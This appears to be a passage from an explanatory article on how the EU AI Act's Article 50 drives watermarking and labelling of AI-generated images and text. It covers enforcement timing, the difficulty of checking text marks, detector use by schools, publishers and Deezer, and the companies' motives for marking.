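Companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 50 and may have to prove individually that they comply, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. A company with a good marking system and a large legal team might prefer that to making a public commitment.

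The list of signatories is also a poor guide to which companies mark their output. In the 2025 tests, pictures from Adobe's Firefly, Midjourney, Stability AI's DreamStudio and xAI all carried some kind of mark, though none of those companies has signed. SpaceXSI, which now offers Grok, marks the text it sells to developers. The signatories include organisations such as Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, whose promises may cover only one or two chatbots. Signing commits a company to a process, so its output still has to be tested to confirm that it is marked.

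Enforcement is too recent to have much of a record. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August, and national market surveillance authorities also help enforce the rules. But for the many systems that were already on sale, the duty became enforceable only on 2 December. Although the maximum fines are known, no one knows how likely a company is to be fined.

Checking compliance will be difficult for text. An official can open a picture's metadata in seconds or send the picture to OpenAI's public checker. To find out whether a chatbot marks its text, the official needs that company's detector and enough text to test. A company that has chosen a faint mark can also blame a failed detection on the passage tested. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect automated inspection to be essential because there are so many systems and so many come from outside the EU. They have published software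 that does this for images.

### Detectors spread without a legal duty

Schools began using content detectors without a law requiring them to. In a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used one in the 2024–25 school year. The figure doesn't show how often they used detectors or whether they acted on the results, but it does show that detectors were common in schools well before the first EU deadline for text watermarks.

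Publishers also use detectors. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on work submitted to its journals and reported in 2025 that 23% of the abstracts from 2024 probably contained AI-written text, as did 5% of the peer reviews. The publisher had a strong interest in the answer and needed nobody's permission to check. It could not have used a watermark test, because the main chatbots its authors were likely to use left no mark that a publisher could read.

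The French music service Deezer built its own detector. In November 2025, it reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of its daily total. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, where they could take attention and royalties from musicians. Because Deezer pays out money according to what people play, it has a commercial reason to identify them.

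These three figures can't be compared, because the poll measures how many people use a detector, while the other two report what a detector found, including any mistakes. They are also little help in estimating how many schools, publishers or platforms bought such tools in 2026. But the organisations or groups of users behind all three could run a detector on their own, which they can't do with a text watermark. Even if every chatbot in Europe now marks its text, most schools will go on using content detectors until watermark tests are easier to access.

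### What made companies mark

There is strong evidence that the law led OpenAI to watermark ChatGPT's text. OpenAI had a working watermark in 2022 but left it unused for nearly four years. It announced textGrain 58 days before the grace period ended, and chose to turn it on by default only for users in the EU. If OpenAI had expected to gain from marking text, it would have had little reason to limit the default to the EU.

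The companies' explanations agree with the timing. Anthropic writes that it and several other major providers are adding marks to comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* connects the company's work on marking text to its commitments under the code. The announcement angered Anthropic customers, so it is hard to see what motive other than compliance would have produced the same schedule, even though companies sometimes blame a law for something they wanted to do anyway.

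The law can also affect people outside the EU. Anthropic can't yet reliably limit its watermark by region, so customers in the United States and Japan get a watermark that neither country requires. OpenAI was able to separate its EU users from the rest. If this becomes easy for all AI companies, the EU's rule will do much less for readers elsewhere.

The main difficulty for this account is that Google was marking Gemini's text in 2024, almost two years before the duty began. Google may have been preparing for the Act, which the EU had already adopted when Google described the system that October, but most of its rivals knew about the same law and waited. Google also had its own search engine and training data to protect from large amounts of unlabelled AI text, and it had already developed SynthID for images.

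Companies began marking AI images voluntarily, before the law required it. OpenAI started adding C2PA records in early 2024, and in 2025 eight of the ten companies with their own models were marking images. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the large companies had their own reasons, such as keeping AI images out of their training data, protecting intellectual property and protecting the platforms that many of them also run. An app company without a platform or a training set has none of these reasons, which is consistent with the much lower rate of marking among apps.

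Only two of the ten companies voluntarily put a visible label on their pictures, although adding one is technically trivial. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute this to the label's effect on the user's experience, not to cost. Companies were more willing to add marks that users wouldn't notice, many of which were easy to remove.

Competition mostly discouraged companies from marking their output. A provider that marks alone risks losing customers who dislike marks, and the apps that charged for removing labels profited from that dislike. But OpenAI adopted SynthID from Google, one of its closest rivals, when it could have built its own image watermark. Once companies have to mark their images anyway, each has a reason to use a mark that already works, and sharing a system spreads the cost of maintaining it.

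Getting small apps to comply with the law is harder than getting large developers to, because most of the large developers already marked their pictures before August 2026 and can afford the staff to comply. Anyone could use the Maastricht team's published software to repeat the survey now that the grace period has ended. If the share of marked systems among the apps and Hugging Face pages has risen well above 28%, that would be better evidence of Article 50's effect than another announcement from OpenAI or Google.
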